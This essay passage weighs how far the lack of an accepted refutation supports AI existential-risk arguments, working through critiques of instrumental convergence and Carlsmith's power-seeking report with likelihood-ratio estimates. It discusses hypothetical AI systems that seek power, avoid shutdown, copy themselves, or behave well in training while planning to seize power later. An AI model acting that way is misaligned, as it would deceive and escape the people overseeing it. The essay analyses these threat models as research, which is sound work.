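*Philosophical Studies* published two other critiques. Nate Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the claim that survival "promotes" most goals requires an account of what promoting a goal is, and that neither of the two main kinds of account supports the frightening conclusion. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that rational agents must tend to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal has not failed to take a necessary means to any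 goal it has, because it no longer has the goal it dropped. For example, someone who gives up wanting to learn the piano isn't irrational for not practising.

Southan, Ward and Semler's conclusion seems to contradict Gallow, who found a bias towards preserving desires. The two papers may be compatible, since Gallow asks which act an agent with random desires would probably choose, while Southan, Ward and Semler ask what rationality requires. But if they conflict, at least one set of referees approved a mistaken claim.

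The change of venue brings in readers who can check a proof in decision theory and gives them a fixed text to check, but it doesn't ensure that every premise gets checked. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that Sia's desires are like a random draw from all possible desires, while admitting that training an AI for a task might well make it want to do that task. Whether training works like a random draw is a machine learning question, and a philosophy journal's referees may have had no view on it.

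The critics also form a small circle. Gallow thanks eleven people for comments, including Sharadin and Elliott Thornley, the critic of the coherence argument. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which argues that instrumental convergence alone doesn't show that AI systems would resist being switched off, uses the same label for Bostrom's thesis as Thorstad does. Four or five papers from people who read one another's drafts should count as fewer than that many independent searches.

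Some people who study AI systems directly have noticed these papers. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a machine-learning paper about a training method that rewards answers a program can check, cites Gallow's argument and another that appears to be the timing problem. It says that the critiques change what experimenters have to show but do not remove the safety concern. It summarizes the second critique as saying that the "timing and dominance" of convergent drives may be more constrained than usually thought. This is much vaguer than the claim that rational agents needn't preserve their goals, and it leaves out the point of the objection.

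Southan's announcement of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* on the Effective Altruism Forum drew no comments. On LessWrong, the paper met the objection that developers will probably build AIs that want to preserve their goals whether or not rationality requires it, because humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that aren't. This is an objection to the importance of the paper's thesis, not to its truth.

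### Books, newspapers and private documents

An author can write a book of several hundred pages without ever numbering the premises of its argument. Gallow complains that Bostrom never explicitly formulates a careful argument for the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, and that Bostrom says only that we can begin to see its outlines. Critics of such a book have to reconstruct the argument before they can attack it, and the author can reply that they got it wrong.

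Newspaper critics have a few hundred words, and often use them for something other than identifying a flaw in the argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reports that one of the most common objections in the media is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI does today. That could be true even if every AI risk argument were sound. The paper adds that the evidence for the distraction claim is thin, since the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment in AI and the alarm about it.

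Press critics sometimes attack a premise. The same paper quotes an interview in which Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said she didn't believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. This contradicts a premise Bostrom defends at length, but an interview leaves little room to explain why the defence fails. A hundred such remarks would add little to the detection probability, because hardly any could become an accepted refutation.

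Colleagues commenting on a private document can be blunt without embarrassing anyone, and an author can drop a bad argument before it gains supporters. Their comments may be better than anything a referee writes, but outsiders mostly can't see them. If ten colleagues found a flaw and the author published anyway, nobody else would know. An outsider who is told that "lots of people commented on the draft" should treat this somewhat like acceptance by a journal, except that no editor could have stopped publication.

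### Objections that hardly anyone read

Supporters who say nobody has refuted an argument often mean they haven't seen a refutation. In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Ben Garfinkel gave examples of relevant criticism by Katja Grace and the essayist Brian Tomasik that few people had read. He also mentioned an exchange between Robin Hanson and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that trailed off. Nobody has to reply on a blog, so a debate can end because one side is busy. A reader who finds it later may assume that whoever wrote last won.

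Replies to critics go unnoticed in the same way. Søren Elverlin gave *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* on video to an online reading group, so anyone looking for answers to Garfinkel would have to know to look there.

Physics has a much longer case of neglect. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that no theory with "hidden variables" could reproduce the predictions of quantum mechanics. Hidden variables are extra facts about a particle that would fix the result of every measurement in advance, so quantum randomness would only reflect our ignorance of them. Many physicists thought the proof had settled the matter.

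Von Neumann assumed that if one quantity is the sum of two others, its average is the sum of their averages. This is true of all ordinary quantum states. He also applied it to hypothetical hidden states, where every quantity has a definite value and its average is that value. In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin along either of two perpendicular directions gives +1 or −1, while measuring the sum of the two, which takes a different experiment, gives +√2 or −√2. But two values that are each +1 or −1 can only add up to −2, 0 or 2. No hidden state can therefore satisfy the assumption, but the observed averages don't require one to.

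The German mathematician and philosopher Grete Hermann pointed this out in 1935. She had discussed quantum mechanics in Leipzig with Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues, some of the best-qualified readers in the world. But she published the criticism in the journal of a small philosophical school and left it out of her summary for a widely read science magazine. In 1952 David Bohm constructed a working hidden-variable theory, which should have made everyone suspicious of the proof. Physicists generally recognised the problem only after John Bell made the same criticism in 1966, apparently without knowing of Hermann's.

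A physicist who said in 1960 that nobody had refuted von Neumann's proof would have been sincere but wrong, because it had been refuted about 25 years earlier. The first three links had all held within three years of the proof's publication, but the fourth failed for three decades, so better critics would not have helped.

Readers of AI risk arguments are less likely to miss a refutation if they search for objections instead of waiting to hear of them. An objection they find may not be widely accepted, but if they are competent to judge it, their own assessment is better evidence than not having heard of a refutation. They can also check whether supporters have answered existing objections. If supporters haven't answered any, the lack of an accepted refutation may reflect a lack of readers.

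### Who decides that an objection is fatal

Hermann's criticism is itself disputed. In 2010 the philosopher Jeffrey Bub argued that she and Bell had misread von Neumann, and that he had meant to exclude only a narrower class of theories. If physicists and philosophers can still argue about a mathematical proof after 75 years, critics of an AI risk argument shouldn't expect a quick verdict.

The choice of judges affects both d and f. Suppose a flawed argument has a 0.5 chance of having drawn a published objection that exposes the flaw, and a sound argument has a 0.5 chance of having drawn a plausible but mistaken one. The table gives illustrative chances that each of three groups of judges would accept each kind of objection.

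| Judges | Accept a correct objection | Accept a mistaken one | d | f | LR for soundness from silence | LR for a flaw from an accepted refutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.475 | 0.35 | 1.24 | 1.4 |
| Committed supporters | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1.05 | 10 |
| Mixed group | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 1.46 | 7 |

Opponents accept nearly every proposed refutation, which raises f, so their announcement that an argument has been refuted means little. Committed supporters accept almost none, which lowers d, so their report that the argument still stands means even less. Silence from the mixed group is the most informative of the three, although its ratio of 1.46 is still small. Anyone who hears that an argument has "never been refuted" should therefore ask whose agreement a refutation would have needed.

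People can also agree about what is wrong with an argument but disagree about whether that refutes it. One defender of the classic arguments told Garfinkel that they were not wrong, only overextended: early writers had a correct but vague picture, mistook it for the whole argument, and later filled in the details. Garfinkel accepted the same theses but still thought it was a mistake to jump from them to a high risk. An unsupported step to the conclusion is a fatal flaw if you are assessing a fixed written version, even if a later version supplies the support, but the same history looks like normal progress if you are assessing a research programme.

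Ambiguous wording makes this worse. Gallow points out that "Sia will be incentivised to get resources" may mean that resources would be useful to her, or that pursuing them would be rational for her. A supporter can defend the first claim when challenged and return to the second afterwards. Opponents will then think they have refuted the argument, while supporters will think the objection missed. To tell whether a refutation has been accepted, an onlooker has to find out which claim each side was discussing.

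### Four months of paid persuasion

Disagreements may persist only because critics and supporters rarely talk for long enough. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and specialists in particular risks, estimated the chances of various disasters, explained their reasons to one another, and could earn money for being persuasive.

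The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this hard to reconcile with participants weighing evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They think it fits better with people seeking confirmation of what they already believed, on questions where nobody would prove them wrong for decades.

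Participants who discussed the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gave more ordinary explanations. One said replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the question. Another missed being able to set up a call to discuss a disagreement. A third commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that one superforecaster, Peter McCluskey, felt as knowledgeable about AI risk as the experts he met in the tournament. The tournament lasted four months, but many participants can't have done much close work on any one argument.

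Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later compared the two groups' accuracy on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while specialists had given them 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, however, the groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relation to their views on long-run risk. An onlooker therefore can't use these scores to decide whose judgement of an AI risk argument to accept.

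### Eight weeks on AI alone

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study, an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants, half of them sceptical and half concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks both groups read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

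The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The odds implied by the concerned group's median were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. Even this narrowing overstates the effect of the discussion, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

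Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown, but the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

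The groups differed more in how much they trusted theoretical arguments with several steps. The concerned participants were willing to rely on them, while the sceptics doubted that they were much use for forecasting and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. Someone with the sceptics' attitude can reject an AI risk argument without believing that any particular step is wrong, so they may spend very little of their 80 hours looking for a flaw.

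Neither study measures d directly. The organisers asked for probabilities of catastrophe, not a list of mistakes in a fixed text, and a participant who gave up one argument might have kept the same forecast because of another. But the studies are the best evidence we have about the fourth link when the two sides engage. They suggest that a sound objection may not move intelligent opponents even when it is clearly explained and they have weeks to consider it.

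AI risk is not unusual in this respect. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) asked 29 scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their beliefs. Most of the projects had used experiments to try to settle the disagreement. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Many in the last group thought both theories had become more precise, or that they now knew when each applied. Organisers of a debate about an AI risk argument might therefore learn more by asking both sides which premise they would now rewrite than by asking for a new probability.

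The Forecasting Research Institute also found that one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The researchers think this is mainly because people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new information. If so, a correct objection could have almost no effect for years after it was published, and then win general acceptance soon after two or three respected supporters of the argument conceded it.

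## A worked estimate for the power-seeking argument

The power-seeking argument suits a worked example because Joe Carlsmith numbered its premises and gave each a probability, and most of his reviewers agreed to publish their answers. He wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in April 2021 while working for Open Philanthropy.

### The premises as Carlsmith states them

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion (*advanced* capability), make and carry out *plans*, and understand what they could gain from power over people (*strategic* awareness). Each premise after the first assumes that the earlier ones are true, so Carlsmith multiplies the six probabilities:

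0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

He therefore put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to over 10%. The result ranged from about 1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

### Who examined it

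Twenty-two people commented on earlier drafts, including Ben Garfinkel, Katja Grace, Rohin Shah and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Open Philanthropy then asked for formal reviews, and twelve of the thirteen reviewers let it publish their answers. Four were philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Nate Soares and Neel Nanda worked on AI safety, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland later worked on *AI 2027*. The others were Garfinkel, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team and an anonymous academic computer scientist. The thirteenth reviewer, an economist, kept their review private.

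The questionnaire, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked reviewers whether they found each section of the argument persuasive, why not if they didn't, and what probability they gave each premise. Reviewers therefore had to consider the fifth premise even if they rejected the first. Critics who choose their own topic seldom do this.

Open Philanthropy also paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for a review by superforecasters, who made forecasts about artificial general intelligence as well. Twenty-one of them first worked alone, then discussed their answers as a team and made their last changes in May 2023.

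The table gives all the probabilities as percentages. The medians for the reviewers leave out missing answers and the premises that Soares merged.

| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Reviewers' median | Reviewers' range | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable | 65 | 70 | 10 to over 99 | 80 |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80 | 80 | 20 to 90 | 90 |
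| 3. Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40 | 58 | 0.1 to 80 | 58 |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65 | 65 | 10 to 95 | 25 |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40 | 50 | under 1 to 95 | 5 |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95 | 85 | under 0.1 to 98 | 40 |
| Overall estimate | 5 | 2.75 | 0.00002 to over 77 | 1 |

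Multiplying the reviewers' median answers for each premise gives about 9%, but their median overall estimate was under 3%. The sceptics doubted different premises, and one low probability is enough to make the product small. Wallace gave the first premise 10%, Garfinkel gave the third 15%, the software engineer gave the fourth 10%, and Aschenbrenner gave the fifth 20%. Anyone who checked the premises one at a time would find majority support for nearly all of them and would overestimate how many reviewers accepted the argument.

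The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that people will build APS systems and find them hard to align. They disagreed with him about what happens next, because they expected people to contain the damage. Carlsmith did not move far towards their view. He found their written reasons unpersuasive, had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower estimates than his, and regarded the sixth premise as largely a question of ethics. But he did become somewhat more sceptical of his own estimate.

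### What the reviewers objected to

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, argued that a misaligned AI would appear in a world full of other powerful agents that could keep it in check. Competition restrains China and Amazon, which have enormous resources and goals of their own, and navies could stop shipments of chips to a rogue system. Carlsmith replied that no single AI needs to take over for humans to lose control. Chimpanzees have lost control of their future to humans even though no single human rules them, and humans could lose control in the same way to many AI systems that compete with one another.

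Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure was much too low. Four other reviewers also gave higher numbers than Carlsmith's, so a count of his critics would include several people who thought he had understated the risk.

Garfinkel found the discussion of instrumental convergence the least convincing part of Carlsmith's argument. He accepted that for most possible objectives, when defined over a detailed enough model of the world, the best policy involves grabbing power. But Carlsmith needs a different claim, which is that if a system people might actually build misbehaves on some inputs because its objectives are wrong, it will probably seek power on some inputs too.

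Garfinkel's counterexample was a system trained with heavy penalties for violence and a penalty for walking through the training building's only fire exit. In a new building with other fire exits, it walks through them but stays non-violent. It is misaligned but does not seek power. Carlsmith called the example useful and granted that the connection to power-seeking was "a lot less clear" in such a case. However, he was more worried about a system that plans to seize power later and therefore behaves well during training, which its trainers reward.

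### Philosophers take up the same step

Thorstad's review also asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence. In 2023 Thorstad used the distinction between finding power useful and pursuing it to criticize Carlsmith's report. Thorstad then criticized the formal results in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and the 2026 paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* combines the two lines of criticism.

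The 2026 paper starts with the point that even a system that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned. The power-seeking argument needs systems that care so little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else, that they would accept disempowering humans to achieve their goals. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The refusal is good evidence that language models understand such instructions better than the crude optimizers in older examples, but poor evidence against Carlsmith's main worry, since a system that was hiding its aims would also refuse.

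The best-known formal support for the step is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. If you start with an agent that gets some reward in each state of its environment, you can make other agents by swapping the rewards between states. At least as many of these agents will prefer a state that keeps more options open as will prefer one that keeps fewer. Shutdown leaves no options, so most of them avoid it.

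Thorstad answers with an example called Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep. The agent can move around inside but never leave, so the theorem now implies that most agents will tend to go there. Engineers have an easy fix if that is right, but if it seems absurd, then counting swapped rewards is little evidence of what a trained agent will do. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her isn't helpful by luck, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help.

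Tarsney, who had given 3.5% as a reviewer, thinks Thorstad's and Gallow's work shows that the convergence claim lacks support, not that it is false. That is a fair reading, but an unsupported step is still a fatal flaw in a fixed written version of the argument.

### The flaw and the four links

The estimate therefore concerns one kind of flaw, an unsupported step from "power would help with most goals" to "misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways". Premises 3 and 4 both depend on this step. Carlsmith told Garfinkel that if the instrumental convergence thesis is false, "things are really looking up", so exposing this flaw would remove most of the argument's support.

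This estimate is for an onlooker who knows who examined the argument and how the two sides usually respond to each other, but who hasn't read any objection to this step or heard of any accepted refutation. The onlooker needs a value for each of the four links. Values marked (J) are judgements.

| Link | Low (J) | Central (J) | High (J) | Likelihood ratio if only this link varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
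| 1. Competent critics engage | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.10 to 1.13 |
| 2. At least one finds the flaw | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.02 to 1.21 |
| 3. Someone states it publicly | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.09 to 1.13 |
| 4. Informed readers accept it and the onlooker hears | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 1.01 to 1.42 |

*Engagement.* The central value is close to 1 because twelve people answered a long questionnaire about this exact text. It is slightly below 1 because there is a small chance that none of them knew enough about both decision theory and machine learning to judge this step. The low value gives more weight to the fact that every reviewer had to cover six premises. The high value assumes that philosophers who later wrote about the step filled any gap the reviewers left.

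*Finding.* The chance that a critic finds a familiar flaw in their own field is about 0.3, and for a flaw at the border of two fields it is perhaps 0.05. This step lies at a border, but a well-known one, so the central value uses the midpoint, 0.175 (J). Reviewers and later academics together number more than fifteen, but many had read or advised one another, so they might be worth about five independent critics (J):

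1 − 0.825^5 ≈ 0.6

The low value supposes four independent critics with a 0.05 chance each (J), and the high value seven with a 0.3 chance each (J).

Twelve of the thirteen reviewers made their reviews public, which suggests a value of about 0.9 for publication. The low value reflects the questionnaire's offer to pass comments privately to a colleague of Carlsmith's and Open Philanthropy's funding of much of the field. The high value reflects the direct questions and the option of anonymity, which two reviewers used.

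The low value for acceptance is based on how little people moved. Carlsmith's estimate at least doubled in the year after the first reviews, and eight weeks of debate hardly changed either side in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. The central value is higher because Carlsmith conceded some points in his replies. The high value assumes that numbered premises and an author who answers critics in public make agreement much easier than usual.

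### The calculation

The links probably succeed or fail together to some extent, so the onlooker can treat the three columns as three scenarios. The false refutation rate, f, rises with the fourth link, because readers who accept correct objections more readily will also accept more mistaken ones. The last two rows show two onlookers' confidence that the step is sound if each were sure which scenario held. They start at 20% (J) and 60% (J).

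| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection probability, d | 0.006 | 0.128 | 0.508 |
| False refutation rate, f (J) | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.93 |
| Probability of the scenario (J) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| From 20% | 20% | 22% | 33% |
| From 60% | 60% | 63% | 74% |

Averaging over the scenarios gives:

average miss probability = 0.3 × 0.994 + 0.5 × 0.872 + 0.2 × 0.492 ≈ 0.833

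average of 1 − f = 0.3 × 0.995 + 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.95 ≈ 0.979

LR = 0.979 / 0.833 ≈ 1.18

The first onlooker should move from 20% to 23%, and the second from 60% to 64%. The ratio would be about 1.10 if the links varied independently, so the choice between whole scenarios and separate links matters less here than the values used.

Acceptance affects the ratio most. With the other links at their central values, certain acceptance would raise the ratio from 1.12 to 2.0. Perfect engagement, perfect critics and full publication, with acceptance still at 0.25, would raise it only to 1.3. Probably few AI risk arguments have had a more thorough organised review than this one. Even so, the lack of an accepted refutation is very weak evidence for the argument, because an objection that exposed a real flaw would probably still be in dispute.

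The ratio applies only to this kind of flaw. If Carlsmith had multiplied his six numbers wrongly, somebody would have told him within days and he would have agreed at once, so the absence of any reported arithmetic error is excellent evidence that the arithmetic is right.

### Reading the objections

The onlooker can easily improve on this estimate by reading the reviews. Garfinkel and Thorstad both included this step among their main objections. If the step is flawed, two of the twelve reviewers found the flaw, which is close to the assumed rate of 0.175 per reviewer.

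The evidence is then a published objection that supporters have not accepted as fatal, rather than silence. With the central values, the chance of that outcome if the step is flawed is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.385. If a sound step of this kind has a 0.4 chance (J) of drawing a plausible objection, and readers would wrongly accept such an objection 5% of the time (J), the chance of the same outcome is 0.4 × 0.95, or 0.38. These two assumptions also give the f of 0.02 used above. The likelihood ratio is 0.99, so the step loses the slight support that silence gave it. If sound steps draw plausible objections with a probability of 0.3 or 0.5 instead, the ratio becomes 0.74 or 1.23.

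Even "not accepted" is debatable. Carlsmith has since written that the claim about usefulness does not by itself show that systems will seek power on the inputs they actually receive. Showing that requires assessing more broadly how well people can control a system's objectives, abilities and circumstances. His report discusses those difficulties, but he now describes that part as more a list of challenges than a direct argument.

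Some readers will see this as a clarification, and others as an author's admission that a step was missing. If it counts as an accepted refutation, the central values give a ratio of 0.128 / 0.02, or 6.4, in favour of the flaw, and the onlooker who began at 60% should fall to 19%. A small difference in how one reads a few sentences by Carlsmith affects the estimate far more than all the uncertainty about the first three links.

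### When the premises are probabilities

The verdict is hard to give partly because Carlsmith assigned probabilities to his premises instead of claiming they were true. He gave the third one 40%. A critic who argues for 15% has not refuted the premise, but if Carlsmith agreed, his overall estimate would fall from 5.1% to 1.9%.

A graded measure fits this kind of argument better. For each objection, one can ask by what factor the final probability would change if Carlsmith accepted it:

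| Value accepted | Factor | New overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel's 15% for premise 3 | 0.38 | 1.9% |
| The superforecasters' 5% for premise 5 | 0.13 | 0.6% |
| Kokotajlo's 75% for premise 3 | 1.9 | 9.6% |

On this measure, a flaw is fatal if correcting it would divide the estimate by some agreed number, perhaps ten. None of these changes is that large. Carlsmith's central estimate also already varied between 1% and 10%, so anyone who saw only that number could not tell whether Garfinkel had persuaded him to make the first change or the estimate had varied as it did before.

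Reviewers' answers can also replace the yes-or-no question about refutation. Suppose the evidence available in 2021 really justified either 40% or 10% for the third premise. Suppose also that a reviewer has a 0.3 chance of answering 15% or less in the first case and a 0.6 chance in the second (J). Of the ten reviewers who gave a comparable number, two answered that low. If the ten are worth four independent ones (J), then 0.8 of them gave low answers and 3.2 did not, and the ratio in favour of 40% is:

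(0.3 / 0.6)^0.8 × (0.7 / 0.4)^3.2 ≈ 3.4

This is stronger evidence than the silence provided, but it depends on reviewers responding to the evidence. If their answers mostly reflect views they already held, the chances of a low answer might be 0.2 and 0.3 (J), and the ratio would drop to 1.1.

The factors are less stable than they look. In the discussion under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel was surprised that his own probabilities for the premises multiplied to only 0.4%, because he would have guessed a couple of per cent. He thought the long chain of premises might have pushed the result down. Another commenter pointed out that adding ten irrelevant premises, each assigned 99%, would cut any estimate by about a tenth. Carlsmith shares the worry, and his appendix restates the argument with three premises, which again come to about 5%. But in *Draft report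 on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, his original announcement, he answered a similar complaint by saying that refusing to split up a claim can hide how many conditions must hold for it to be true. Critics should probably estimate the conclusion directly as well as premise by premise, and use any gap between the two estimates to judge how far to trust either.

### Objections to the exercise

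Nearly every input is a guess, so the individual figures aren't reliable to two decimal places, and the result is best reported as "somewhere between 1 and 2". The estimate is still precise enough to rule out a ratio of 10, which would require d to be about 0.9 and the four links to average over 0.97. A value that high for acceptance is implausible given Carlsmith's exchanges with his reviewers. Open Philanthropy defended rough probabilities on similar grounds in its questionnaire, as more useful than words like "plausible" and "significant risk".

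But a precise number can provoke ridicule and distract readers from the reasons behind it. Thorstad got 0.00002% by multiplying six answers, two of them below 1%. One commenter on the reviews said they guffawed at it and told the reviewers to practise calibration. Another replied that there is nothing wrong in principle with extreme probabilities. Neither commenter addressed Thorstad's reasons for doubting instrumental convergence. Anyone who publishes an estimate of d risks the same response, so they should give their reasons before the number.

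A second danger is counting one critic several times. Thorstad appears in the record as a commissioned reviewer, a blogger, the author of a 2024 working paper and the author of a 2026 paper. Garfinkel commented on early drafts, is cited in the report, and then reviewed it. A reader who treats "thirteen reviewers", "five years in print" and "a literature in philosophy journals" as separate evidence will count both of them two or three times. If each of these three proxies seemed to justify a ratio of 1.18, multiplying them would give 1.64, though they all describe much the same hours of reading. Using the four links reduces the problem because each critic's effort enters only once, through the effective number in the second link, though choosing that number still takes judgement.

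A subtler problem is that selection can lead us to count the same evidence twice. People repeat an argument partly because nobody they know can quickly rebut it, so arguments with obvious flaws tend to be dropped before they become famous. Suppose 20 of 100 new arguments are sound, and early readers discard half of the 80 flawed ones before anyone else hears of them. A third of the 60 survivors are sound. A starting probability of one third therefore already accounts for the early readers' failure to rebut the argument, and applying their likelihood ratio of 2 again would wrongly raise it to 50%. For Carlsmith's report, the 22 people who commented on drafts did this early filtering, so the count of critics should start with the published version, as it does above.

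If you can check the argument yourself, you have little reason to rely on other people's silence. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all possible flaws are easy and half are hard, that you would notice an easy flaw with probability 0.8 and a hard one with probability 0.1, and that d is 0.25 for easy flaws and 0.03 for hard ones. Before you read the argument, the silence gives a ratio of 1.16. Reading it and finding nothing gives a much larger ratio, 1.8. After that, the silence gives only 1.08, because any remaining flaw is probably a hard one. The silence keeps more of its value if you can judge the decision theory but not the machine learning, because the critics may have searched where you could not.

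### Simpler substitutes

The quickest alternative is to estimate only the weakest link and take the upper limit it sets. With acceptance at 0.25, the ratio cannot exceed 1 / 0.75, or 1.33. This needs one judgement where the full calculation needed more than twenty, and it leads to nearly the same conclusion. But it gives only an upper limit, and it requires knowing which link is weakest. Someone who assumed that finding the flaw was the weakest link, and gave it 0.6, would get an upper limit of 2.5.

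A coarse scale of scrutiny, from "hardly anyone has read it" to "several fields have reviewed it in public", is easier to agree on, but two grades work better than one. The first is for how likely critics were to find and publish a flaw, and the second is for how likely informed readers were to accept that it was a flaw. A single grade would put Carlsmith's report near the top and so suggest that its survival is strong evidence for its argument. The table uses illustrative values for each grade and assumes that f is 0.

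| | Readers seldom settle such objections (0.2) | Readers usually settle them (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Critics unlikely to publish the flaw (0.1) | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| Critics fairly likely to publish it (0.5) | 1.11 | 1.54 |

Carlsmith's report belongs in the bottom row, close to the left-hand column. Carlsmith and his critics could move it to the right by agreeing in advance on what an objection to each premise would have to show before he would change his probability for that premise, but another round of reviews would not move it.
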